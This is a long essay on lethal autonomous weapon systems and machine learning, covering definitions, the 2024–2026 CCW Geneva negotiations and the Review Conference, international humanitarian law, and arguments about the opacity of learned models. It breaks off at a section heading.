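# Lethal autonomous weapons and machine learning: definitions, opacity, brittleness and vulnerability to deception

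## Autonomous weapons, written rules and learned models

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Examples include ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar signal and, under broader definitions, landmines. For more than a decade, states have met in Geneva to discuss how to regulate some of these weapons, known as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. States and scholars still dispute which weapons count as LAWS.

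Every AWS needs a way to distinguish targets from everything else. For decades, engineers wrote down the conditions that a target must meet. With machine learning, developers instead fit a program to many examples, and this fitting produces the program's decision rule. Many scholars hold that weapons built on learned software are harder to understand, fail more abruptly in new conditions and are easier to deceive than weapons that follow written rules.

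### From sensor reading to attack

When a warship's radar picks up echoes, the ship's software first has to separate those of real objects from those of waves and rain, which is called detection. Identification assigns an object to a category, such as missile or aircraft. Tracking joins successive echoes into a path. Selection marks the object for attack, and engagement is the firing itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls selecting and attacking the "critical functions" of a weapon. In its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), selecting covers everything from the search for a target to the choice of one.

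A crew can hand any of these steps to software and keep the rest. The software may detect and track an object while an officer identifies it and fires. It may handle every step up to a recommendation, then wait for the officer's consent. Or it may run the whole sequence while the officer watches, with a switch to stop it. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, spread over several functions, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes it, but the definition of an AWS sets a threshold. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the United States Department of Defense's definition as the standard one. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even when an operator supervises and can override it. The definition excludes a missile that steers itself towards a target that a person has already picked.

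The person who activates an AWS chooses the place, the duration and the target profile, which is the set of characteristics the weapon treats as indicating a target, such as a radar signature, a shape, or a speed and direction of travel. That person does not choose the specific object the weapon will strike or the moment it will strike. The ICRC illustrates this with a landmine. A mine may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes its mechanism wholly predictable, but nobody can foresee who will step on it. Autonomy therefore brings some unpredictability even without machine learning.

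### A gun that follows written rules

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, and it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets on its own, then assess whether it has destroyed them. A person can also be involved. In *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the current version where operators visually identify a target before the gun engages it.

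Air-defence systems of this type generally run on simple written rules. As the ICRC describes them, the weapon fires if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and on a specific trajectory. A stripped-down version, with invented figures, might read:

- the object is less than 2 kilometres away and getting closer;
- its present course would take it within 300 metres of the ship;
- its speed lies between 200 and 1,200 metres per second.

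A missile 1.9 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second on a course that passes 40 metres from the bow, meets all three conditions, so the gun fires. The crew had about six seconds to respond, which is why navies automate the sequence. A helicopter approaching at 60 metres per second fails the speed condition, so the gun does not fire. In both cases an engineer can identify the line of the program that determined the result, and can work out beforehand what the gun would do for any combination of distance, course and speed.

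A readable rule can still be wrong. A friendly jet returning low towards the ship at 250 metres per second could meet every condition, because the conditions describe only how an aircraft moves, not whose it is. Air-defence systems have hit friendly aircraft. But an engineer who reads these three lines can see that danger in advance, and can add a condition or tell crews to switch the gun off when their own aircraft are near.

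### A munition that follows a learned model

A munition might circle above a road, using a camera to search for mobile rocket launchers. Nobody knows how to write rules about the brightness of individual pixels that would identify a launcher from every angle, in any light, even when it is half under a tree. So the developers collect training data, consisting of many thousands of photographs that people have each given a label such as "launcher", "lorry" or "tractor".

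The program they fit to these photographs is usually a neural network, which is a very long formula. It multiplies the numbers that make up an image by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats these steps through many layers, then outputs one number for each label. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the outputs. The training program runs a photograph through the formula, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the whole collection, errors become rare. Training produces a file of weights, often millions of them, none of which a person chose.

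The developers test the network on a test set of labelled photographs that they kept out of the training. The share that it classifies correctly is its test accuracy. The ICRC points out that such a test measures performance only on the images in the set, since nobody can assemble every image that the system might meet in use. In the ICRC's example, a network trained on photographs of cats on chairs may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or may label an empty chair as a cat. If every cat in the test set also sits on a chair, the test will not reveal either error.

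In use, the network gives each new image a set of raw scores, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts these into shares that add up to one. Each share is the exponential of its raw score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the raw scores for an image are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "tractor". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the launcher's share is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94, which is the confidence score. If the developers have set the threshold for attack at 0.90, this score is high enough for the munition to dive.

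An engineer can trace the munition's attack to the image's score of 0.94, which exceeded the threshold of 0.90. But no line of the program explains why the image scored 0.94, because the model calculated that score from its weights.

### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.94 does not necessarily mean a 94 per cent chance that the object is a launcher. The ICRC illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose software labels an object "89% stop sign". It asks what that figure implies about reliability, and whether 99.9 per cent would be enough if that too is only an estimate.

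One difficulty is that the formula makes the shares add up to one across the listed labels, even when the object fits none of them. A fire engine with its ladder raised is not a launcher, lorry or tractor, but if its raw score for "launcher" exceeds the other two by a few points, its "launcher" share will also be above 0.90. Developers can add a label for "something else", which helps to the extent that the training photographs under that label resemble the objects the system encounters on the road.

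The meaning of a score also depends on how common the targets are. Imagine a test set of 500 launchers and 500 lorries, in which 475 of the launchers and 25 of the lorries score above the threshold. Of these 500 alarms 95 per cent are correct. Then the munition flies over a region with 20 launchers and 1,980 lorries. If the network performs exactly as well as before, 19 launchers and 99 lorries will score above the threshold, and five alarms in six are now false. Nothing about the network has changed; the mix of vehicles has. Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms at the price of missing more launchers. (These figures are invented too, but the effect is general, and a rule-based detector with the same error rates would suffer from it equally.)

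Finally, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that people can craft inputs that a deep neural network, one with many layers, misidentifies with high confidence. A confidence threshold does not protect against these errors.

### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

The gun and the munition are both AWS, but only the munition uses machine learning. Being an AWS and using machine learning are independent properties. Most of the AWS in service at the time of the ICRC's 2019 study used simple rule-based software. The study cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an AWS, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are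 already here* (2017), which summarises the same institute's findings, dates automatic target recognition to the 1970s and describes machine learning in weapons as still experimental. The description of machine learning is now out of date. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends.

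Much of the machine learning that armed forces use is not in weapons. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* mention logistics, surveillance and the analysis of intelligence. Decision-support systems are closer to the use of force, because they recommend targets to people, but they do not apply force themselves. They are therefore not AWS, though they may contain the same model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a case in which security staff use an opaque learned model to flag possible threats. When the model makes an error that nobody foresaw, the person responsible for the next step can still catch it. An AWS using the same model would remove that chance. The model has the same faults in either system, but autonomy determines how far their effects spread before a person can stop them.

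Real systems also mix the two kinds of software. The ICRC reports that self-driving cars generally use learned models to process camera images and written rules for decisions and control. In the circling munition, a learned model produces the image scores, but the 0.90 threshold is a written rule. A limit on the search area or a timer that disarms the weapon would also be a written rule. The term "learned" therefore describes only one part of such a weapon, and the written rules can limit what that part is able to do.

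### Frozen models and learning in use

Developers usually stop training a model before they put it to use and leave its weights fixed, so a weapon that "learns" does not usually rewrite its own software during a battle. The ICRC calls this off-line learning and says the practical reason for it is that combining training and use leads to more errors and failures. Some programs keep adjusting their weights in use (online learning). One of them, a public chatbot, soon produced extremist statements in response to what people typed to it.

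The distinction matters because some of the strongest objections to autonomous weapons apply only to online learning. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that altered its own program in real time would almost certainly fail the testing that armed forces require before fielding it. They therefore advise against including such learning in the definition of autonomy, because doing so would settle the debate in advance. The ICRC's example of an opaque weapon is also one whose functioning changes after activation.

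A frozen model, by contrast, returns the same score whenever it is given the same image, apart from rounding errors, just as the rule-based gun returns the same answer for the same speed and course. It can be unpredictable only in the sense that nobody can tell how it will score a new image without running it.

### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to AWS as it does to other weapons. Three of its rules apply most directly to choosing targets. For many states, the main treaty text for these rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

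*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it would, in the circumstances at the time, bring a definite military advantage. Attackers may not target combatants who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

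All three require a judgement about circumstances, which in the ICRC's view only people can make. Whoever activates an AWS must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down, would be lawful. This takes more than accurate recognition. For example, a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective for as long as it is used that way. Even a classifier that recognised lorries perfectly would not establish whether a particular lorry was in military use that day.

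### The claim

Critics of learned models in weapons name three faults. *Opacity* means that people cannot say why a system gave an output or foresee its next one. *Brittleness* means that a modest change in conditions, such as snow on a road that the developers photographed only in summer, can cause a large, abrupt loss of performance. *Adversarial vulnerability* means that someone can deliberately deceive the model. They can use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model misjudges them, or data poisoning, which corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.

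Hand-written software can also be opaque, brittle and vulnerable to deception. Horowitz and colleagues observe that systems of if-then rules often perform poorly in novel situations because they can follow only the rules they contain. The ICRC notes that even rule-based software becomes less predictable as it grows more complex. An enemy who knows that a gun is programmed to ignore slow objects can deceive it by sending slow ones. A fair comparison is also difficult because developers tend to use machine learning for tasks, such as finding a launcher under a tree, for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. The claim to examine is therefore that learned models are more opaque, more brittle and easier to deceive than rule-based systems, by enough to affect whether people can lawfully use them to select and attack targets.

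## How treaty texts and scholars separate lethal autonomous weapons from the wider class

Governments, the ICRC and campaign groups all define an autonomous weapon by what it does after a person switches it on. They disagree about how much a person can decide beforehand if the weapon is still to count as autonomous, and about whether it must be able to kill. The answers determine whether a future treaty would cover only newer weapons, such as drones that search for targets with a camera, or also the ship-defence guns that navies have used since 1980.

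### American, Red Cross and British definitions

The United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (January 2023 edition, quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that a crew fires at one particular ship belongs in this category.

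The two definitions use different verbs, one covering what a weapon *can* do and the other what its makers or users *intend* it to do. A drone built to attack vehicles that an operator has marked fits both descriptions if its software could also pick vehicles by itself. Delegates in Geneva argued over the same choice of verb in 2026.

The ICRC's shorter definition covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention, and it has no separate category for weapons with a particular intended use. In 2015 the ICRC counted identifying a target as part of selecting it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

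The United Kingdom took a much narrower view in 2018. According to Sari, it told other states that systems such as the Phalanx gun detect targets using parameters that a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target on the basis of their own reasoning. On this view, a weapon that applies a rule somebody else wrote is not selecting a target. The same test would probably exclude most weapons built on learned models, because a model with frozen weights also applies a fixed formula to whatever its sensor records. By 2023 the United Kingdom had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States in proposing draft treaty articles with a definition closer to the American one, describing weapons that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force".

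### What selecting a target involves

The verb "select" has no agreed meaning in the law of armed conflict. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, therefore uses NATO's targeting doctrine to examine how armed forces select targets in practice.

For a planned strike, the alliance's political council first approves the kinds of target that military staff may consider. Intelligence staff then locate and describe individual objects, and commands put the ones they want to pursue on a candidate list. Reviewers check the quality of the intelligence and whether each object is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank the objects that pass and approve some for attack. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that they are aiming at the object the commander approved. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff go through a shorter version of similar checks.

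Selection in this sense is a series of filters, and a weapon can take over some of them without the others. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates applies none. A weapon that applied all of them would need nearly the computing power and access to intelligence of a headquarters, which Sari considers unrealistic for now. Some weapons fall between these extremes, with an operator choosing a category of target and an area to search. Sari's example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks any emitter that matches without human confirmation.

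Even with a Harpy, people do part of the selecting when they choose the signatures in the library. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how much of this work it does after activation.

The division of labour has legal consequences. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target, one of the precautions in attack, applies to the particular person or object that the attackers are about to strike, not to a category. Mobile rocket launchers may well be military objectives as a class, but that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. An operator who activates the weapon without knowing which object it will find cannot finish verifying the target at that point.

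The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch, so an operator who cannot vouch in advance for every match the weapon might make may not launch it. Sari's view leaves part of the verification until after activation, when only the weapon can do it. On both views, the legality of an attack depends partly on how reliably the software matches objects to categories, which is where critics think learned models are weakest.

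### How the Geneva wording changed

The parties to the CCW discuss LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopts its conclusions by consensus. In 2019 the Group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was among the essential characteristics of these weapons. The word "or" made this so broad that, read literally, it would apply to a drone that only identified vehicles for its pilot.

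Since 2024 the Group has worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The August 2024 version covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". In November 2024 the Chair dropped the phrase about support, which might have covered software that only assists people. The new version described systems able "to identify and/or select, and engage a target".

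Delegations then disagreed over whether to join the functions with "and" or "and/or". With "and", a weapon counts only if it performs all of them without human intervention, so each added function can narrow the class. States that preferred "and" did not want to regulate weapons they already used lawfully, while those that preferred "and/or" feared loopholes. For example, an army could have a soldier click "approve" on every target a machine proposed, then claim that a human had selected the targets.

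On 12 May 2025 the Chair tried to end the argument by deleting "identify", so that the draft described a system "that can select and engage a target". He explained that selecting already included identifying. Several states replied that these are separate phases of targeting and that the shorter wording blurred the boundary with weapons outside the Group's remit. In September the ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection ten years earlier, suggested restoring the verb and defining it as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a profile that people had set beforehand. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that delegations discussed the ICRC's wording on the last day of that session.

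The next draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, brought back "identify" but left out the definition. It described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can perform all three functions with no human operator stepping in. Three clauses qualified this description:

- a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets;
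- it still counts if someone can use it without causing loss of life;
- states may modify the description later, and may exclude certain types of system.

At the next session, in March 2026, some delegations objected that the clause about parameters could cover homing missiles, which armed forces have long used lawfully. The Chair responded by adding an exception, which he reworded in the draft of 5 June 2026 and again during the final session. In the June version, a system falls outside the description when the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. The main description changed little, although it now referred to "a human operating the system" instead of a human operator.

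Sari thinks using the three verbs is a mistake because each has several meanings in the Group's own records. "Identify", for example, can mean detecting something, matching it to a profile, recognising one particular object, writing the profile, or judging that a target is lawful. He also thinks "and/or" does not solve the problem, because a human who keeps any of the functions is in effect picking the targets in advance. He would return to "select and engage", define "select" broadly, and concentrate on which tasks people perform and which they delegate.

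This would remove some confusion, but it wouldn't settle how to classify a weapon when a soldier only clicks "approve". Under the Chair's exception, the answer depends on whether that soldier has "determined" the target. If a click is enough, the weapon falls outside the description, however many verbs the description contains.

### Capability and the "specific group of targets"

The Group adopted its final report, which describes LAWS in paragraph 25, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the Chair stated for the record how the Group understood that paragraph. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The Group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not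 adopted them.

One such proposal came from India, which wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". In the transcript of an earlier meeting that week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called this a loophole and Mexico said that it would exclude a whole range of systems. For example, the manufacturer of the drone with two modes could truthfully say that it designed the drone for targets marked by an operator. Under the Chair's reading, the drone is still a LAWS because it can select its own targets. However, this reading also means that a software update can change whether a system counts as a LAWS. A camera drone that cannot select targets today might be able to do so tomorrow with a new file of weights.

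The Chair also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" applies to a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. It does not apply to a category within which the system decides which objects to attack. If an officer sees six rocket launchers parked in a wood and sends a munition against those six, the exception applies, even if the munition chooses which of them to hit. A munition sent to attack any rocket launcher in the valley falls outside the exception and is a LAWS.

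Some delegations had wanted a stricter rule. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia backed an ICRC suggestion to write "group of specific targets", which in Bangladesh's view would make clear that a human had determined every target in the group. The Chair refused, saying that if people had to pick out each member individually, the word "group" would be superfluous. The text could then refer to a specific target or targets, as Mexico proposed.

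An operator's assessment of a target can also go out of date. Six launchers that an officer saw at noon may have left by evening, and a farmer's lorry may be standing in the same clearing. Ireland pointed out that the assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it ranges, and it supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The Chair's revised draft added a reference to "the moment of engagement", which he said was meant for systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets.

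### The dispute over "lethal"

The word "lethal" is in the Group's title and mandate, but states have never agreed on what it adds. The May 2025 draft defined it as "the capacity to cause death to a person". In September 2025 the Chair removed that definition as unnecessary.

At the final session in 2026, South Korea and Australia supported adding "with lethal force" to the main description, so that lethality would appear there as well as in the name. They had proposed the same phrase with five other states in 2023. Australia argued that the text had to be based on lethality but should also cover lethal weapons used in a non-lethal way. To meet the description with the added words, a system would have to be capable of applying lethal force but would not have to kill anyone in a given attack.

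Panama objected to the addition of "lethal", saying that international humanitarian law contains no such concept. The law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and it also protects civilian objects. Panama's delegate asked whether the text would cover a weapon that caused her to lose a limb but did not kill her. Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand also opposed the addition or were wary of it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to drop "lethal" from the name.

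The compromise depended on the clause on non-lethal use. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation said it could accept "with lethal force" as long as the clause stayed unchanged. The Chair added the phrase to his revised draft on this basis and described the main description and the clause as a package. Before the adoption, he stated that the clause concerns a system's effects, while "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement. To fit the description, a weapon must therefore be able to kill, but it need not do so in any particular use.

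On this reading, LAWS are a very large subset of AWS. An explosive charge that can destroy a radar can also kill its operators, as can almost anything else that armed forces would mount on an autonomous weapon. The word "lethal" excludes only systems that cannot kill, which might include a drone that catches other drones in a net. An anti-tank munition would still count as lethal even if a state promised to fire it only at empty tanks.

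### Function or technology

None of these definitions mentions machine learning. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), on the Geneva talks, likewise says that what a weapon does makes it autonomous, and that not all autonomous weapons use AI. In the final session, Bulgaria praised paragraph 25 for being "technology agnostic", and Nigeria called it technologically neutral. The December 2025 draft mentions machine learning only in a separate provision on systems that might change their own mission parameters in use.

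States could instead have defined LAWS as weapons that select targets with a learned model. This definition would focus on the properties that worry critics most and exclude older systems whose rules engineers can read. In the final session, Czechia did not want the description to cover air and missile defences automatically, because they have to react to incoming threats very quickly. Most of these defences run on written rules, so a definition based on machine learning would also exclude them without a special exception.

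But the boundary would be hard to draw, because states would have to decide how much learning is too much in a system that also uses written rules. For example, a weapon might use a neural network only to remove noise from its radar picture, then apply written rules to choose a target. The definition could also become outdated quickly. Cameroon warned that the technology is changing fast and wanted rules that could keep up with it.

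Checking compliance would also be difficult. An inspector can learn something about whether a weapon selects its own targets by watching it operate, but would probably need to see the software to find out whether engineers wrote its rules or fitted them to data. Türkiye stated before the adoption that nothing in the Group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

The strongest reason to define these weapons by function is that the basic legal problem does not depend on the software. Whoever launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will strike, even though its library of radar signatures involves no machine learning. Lundgren and Wood leave learning during use out of the definition, and their reason applies to machine learning in general. If the definition covered only weapons that use machine learning, researchers could not use it to ask whether those weapons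 are worse than rule-based ones.

A functional definition has its own drawback, since it groups together weapons with very different risks. Yasmin Afina, whose doctoral thesis Sari cites, objects that the focus on LAWS is too narrow, because other military uses of AI raise just as many legal questions about targeting. Software that recommends targets to people is one example.

### Six systems compared

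The table applies paragraph 25, as the Chair explained it, to six kinds of system.

| System | What people decide | What the system decides | Is it a LAWS? | Does it need a learned model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-guided gun in automatic mode | The firing criteria and when to switch the gun on | Which object to shoot, and when | Yes, though some states want air defences left out | No |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | The search area and the library of signatures | Which radar to attack, and when | Yes | No |
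| Landmine | Where to lay it | Nothing; it reacts to pressure or proximity | No, on the prevailing view | No |
| Missile locked on by its operator | The specific target | How to steer towards it | No | No |
| Drone that picks targets by machine vision | The search area and the category of target | Which object to attack, and when | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-support system | Whether to attack | Which objects to recommend | No | No, though many use one |

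The gun is the hardest case because the two parts of the paragraph can lead to different conclusions. Its crew may run it automatically or approve each target themselves. According to the Chair, classification depends on capability, so a gun with an automatic mode is a LAWS even while that mode is switched off. But the exception depends on who determines the target in a particular attack, so the gun seems to fall outside the description when the crew does. The Chair said only that the provisions should be read together. One way to reconcile them is to treat the gun as a LAWS in general but exempt attacks in which a person chose the target.

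Whether mines fall within the definition is also a matter of interpretation. Sari excludes them because they do not compare candidate targets or apply criteria to distinguish between them. The United States has pointed out that another CCW protocol already regulates mines. Yet a pressure plate that reacts only above a certain weight does apply a very crude criterion, and the ICRC has long used mines to explain autonomy. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on LAWS that target people, and described weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, words that also appear in the CCW's definition of a mine.

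The same missile can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how its user sets it to search. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. If the crew fires one into an area where they expect it to find a particular ship, the crew has selected the target. If they widen the search area so that the missile can attack any ship of a certain class, Sari considers the missile much closer to a Harpy.

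Whether the exception covers the vision-guided drone is usually a question of fact. It applies if an operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the drone only follows it. A United Nations panel attributed a "fire, forget and find" capability to the Turkish Kargu-2, a small munition reportedly used in Libya in 2020. If that description was accurate, the Kargu-2 belongs with the drones that pick their own targets.

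Decision-support software is outside the class because it does not apply force, but this could change if an army connected it directly to a weapon. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and other components, which need not share a casing. For the final session, the Chair replaced "functionally integrated" with the simpler "that operate together". Australia had said it did not understand the text to cover systems that only supply information to a LAWS. But if a recommendation reached a launcher and set off an attack without anyone's approval, the software and the launcher together would be identifying, selecting and engaging the target.

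### The Review Conference of November 2026

Paragraph 25 is not yet law. The Chair called it a working characterization. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations, and repeated its position that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do next.

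By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the Group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked the conference for a mandate to negotiate, within one year, a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

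The ICRC also wanted negotiations to start in 2027. In its August paper, it urged states to keep paragraph 25 without narrowing it and to add two rules. The first would ban LAWS that target people, and the second would restrict other LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would reduce the risk from changes in an object's use, because a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

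Russia opposed additional restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no convincing argument for them, saying that existing law already applies to weapons that use AI, and it expected such weapons to reduce the harm of attacks. It also said that each state should decide how humans control them. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced important deletions from the Group's report at the last minute, and said that another round of discussion without negotiation would solve nothing.

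The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Group of Governmental Experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that most countries favoured a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

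Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate watered down. The next two years of work will again depend on consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol even if every other party supported it.

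## The argument that learned systems are opaque in a way that matters for weapons

Commanders use plenty of equipment whose workings they could not explain, so it is not enough for critics of learned models to point out that nobody can read a file of weights. They have to connect the unreadable weights to something the law requires of the person who launches the weapon. The usual argument runs like this:

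1. A commander may lawfully use a weapon only if the commander can foresee its effects well enough to judge whether they will be lawful.
2. That foresight has to come either from understanding how the weapon picks its targets or from a reliable record of its behaviour in similar conditions.
3. Learned models weaken both sources of foresight. People cannot understand them in the relevant way, and their record in one set of conditions is a poor guide to the next.

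If these premises are right, a commander who launches a weapon with a learned model has less basis for predicting what the weapon will do than one whose weapon follows written rules. That alone does not make the launch unlawful, because the law of armed conflict does not quantify how much foresight is enough. An argument for a ban needs the further premise that the remaining foresight is too little, at least for some weapons in some places.

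### How much a commander has to foresee

In a weak form, the claim about foresight is hard to dispute. An artillery officer does not know where each shell will land, but knows from firing trials roughly how widely shells scatter at a given range. That is enough to judge whether a school 800 metres from the aim point is in danger, without having to explain the chemistry of the propellant.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes control over an autonomous system in similar terms. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave where it is used, including the conditions in which it will fail, and to correct it when it does. Knowing those conditions matters more with a classifier than with a shell, because a shell's misses cluster around a point that the officer chose. A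 munition whose classifier mistakes a fire engine for a rocket launcher will fly accurately to the fire engine, wherever it is in the search area. A commander can therefore learn little from an average error rate about who is at risk unless somebody also knows which objects the model confuses with each other.

A stronger form of the premise is that somebody must be able to explain the weapon's choices. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the weapons-law campaign group Article 36, proposes making this a legal requirement. The requirement would prohibit some ways of building a system outright, and would help national weapon reviewers and those who judge the legality of an attack afterwards. States have not gone that far. According to the United Nations transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the chair of the GGE said that the Group's agreed measures to reduce risk rest on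 a requirement that people can understand the use and "anticipated effects" of LAWS in different circumstances. This wording requires people to understand the effects, so enough trial results might satisfy it without anyone knowing what the weights do.

### Secrecy, expertise and the form of the model

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons that people call systems opaque. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret. Most people lack the skill to read code. And with machine learning, the scale and form of the model can prevent even a reader with full access and every relevant skill from understanding it.

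Secrecy is as much of a problem with written rules as with learned systems. A navy that buys a gun may never see the manufacturer's code, and armed forces have good reason to hide their libraries of radar signatures. Access would solve this problem. Lack of expertise also affects both kinds of software, because a ship's officer who cannot read code will not understand it just because a person wrote it. Training or an engineer on the staff would help.

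The remaining source of opacity is the form of the model. Burrell gives the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to spot an 8 would probably mention two closed loops, one above the other. The network does not divide the task into loops and strokes, and the patterns in its middle layer do not match anything a person would name. Larger models are even harder to understand. Reading a million weights at one per second would take about eleven and a half days without a break, and the reader would learn very little because each weight's contribution depends on the others.

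*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* builds on Burrell to distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because people lack the skill or time to examine them, from those that are opaque in principle, because no human could understand them. It argues that virtually every model trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways. The claim about practice is convincing. The paper points out that, apart from any mathematical difficulty, developers who retrain a model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

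The claim that learned systems are opaque in principle is harder to defend. An engineer with a frozen model can repeat every multiplication that led to a score, but lacks a translation of that arithmetic into features people could check against the photograph, such as a launch tube or a ladder. Researchers have built tools to attempt this translation. No one has shown that these tools must fail, and only experiments can determine how well they work.

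Programmers may object that no one fully understands large hand-written programs either. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. When he wrote, the F-35 fighter had more than 20 million lines of code, which would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors even at the lower rates. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, because of a problem nobody had found in testing. Scharre considers neural networks the harder case, but he thinks both kinds of system can be too complex for even their designers to understand.

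Written software and learned networks differ only by degree in how much of them one person can grasp, and a huge program may well be worse than a small network. But a large program is built in parts. One team writes the navigation and another the radar processing, each to a specification, and a reviewer can compare the code with that specification. No specification defines what a launcher looks like in pixels, so a reviewer has nothing to compare a network's weights with. Retraining the network to correct one error may also change its scores for other images. Being able to check each part against a stated intention looks more like a difference of kind, at least with present methods.

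### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

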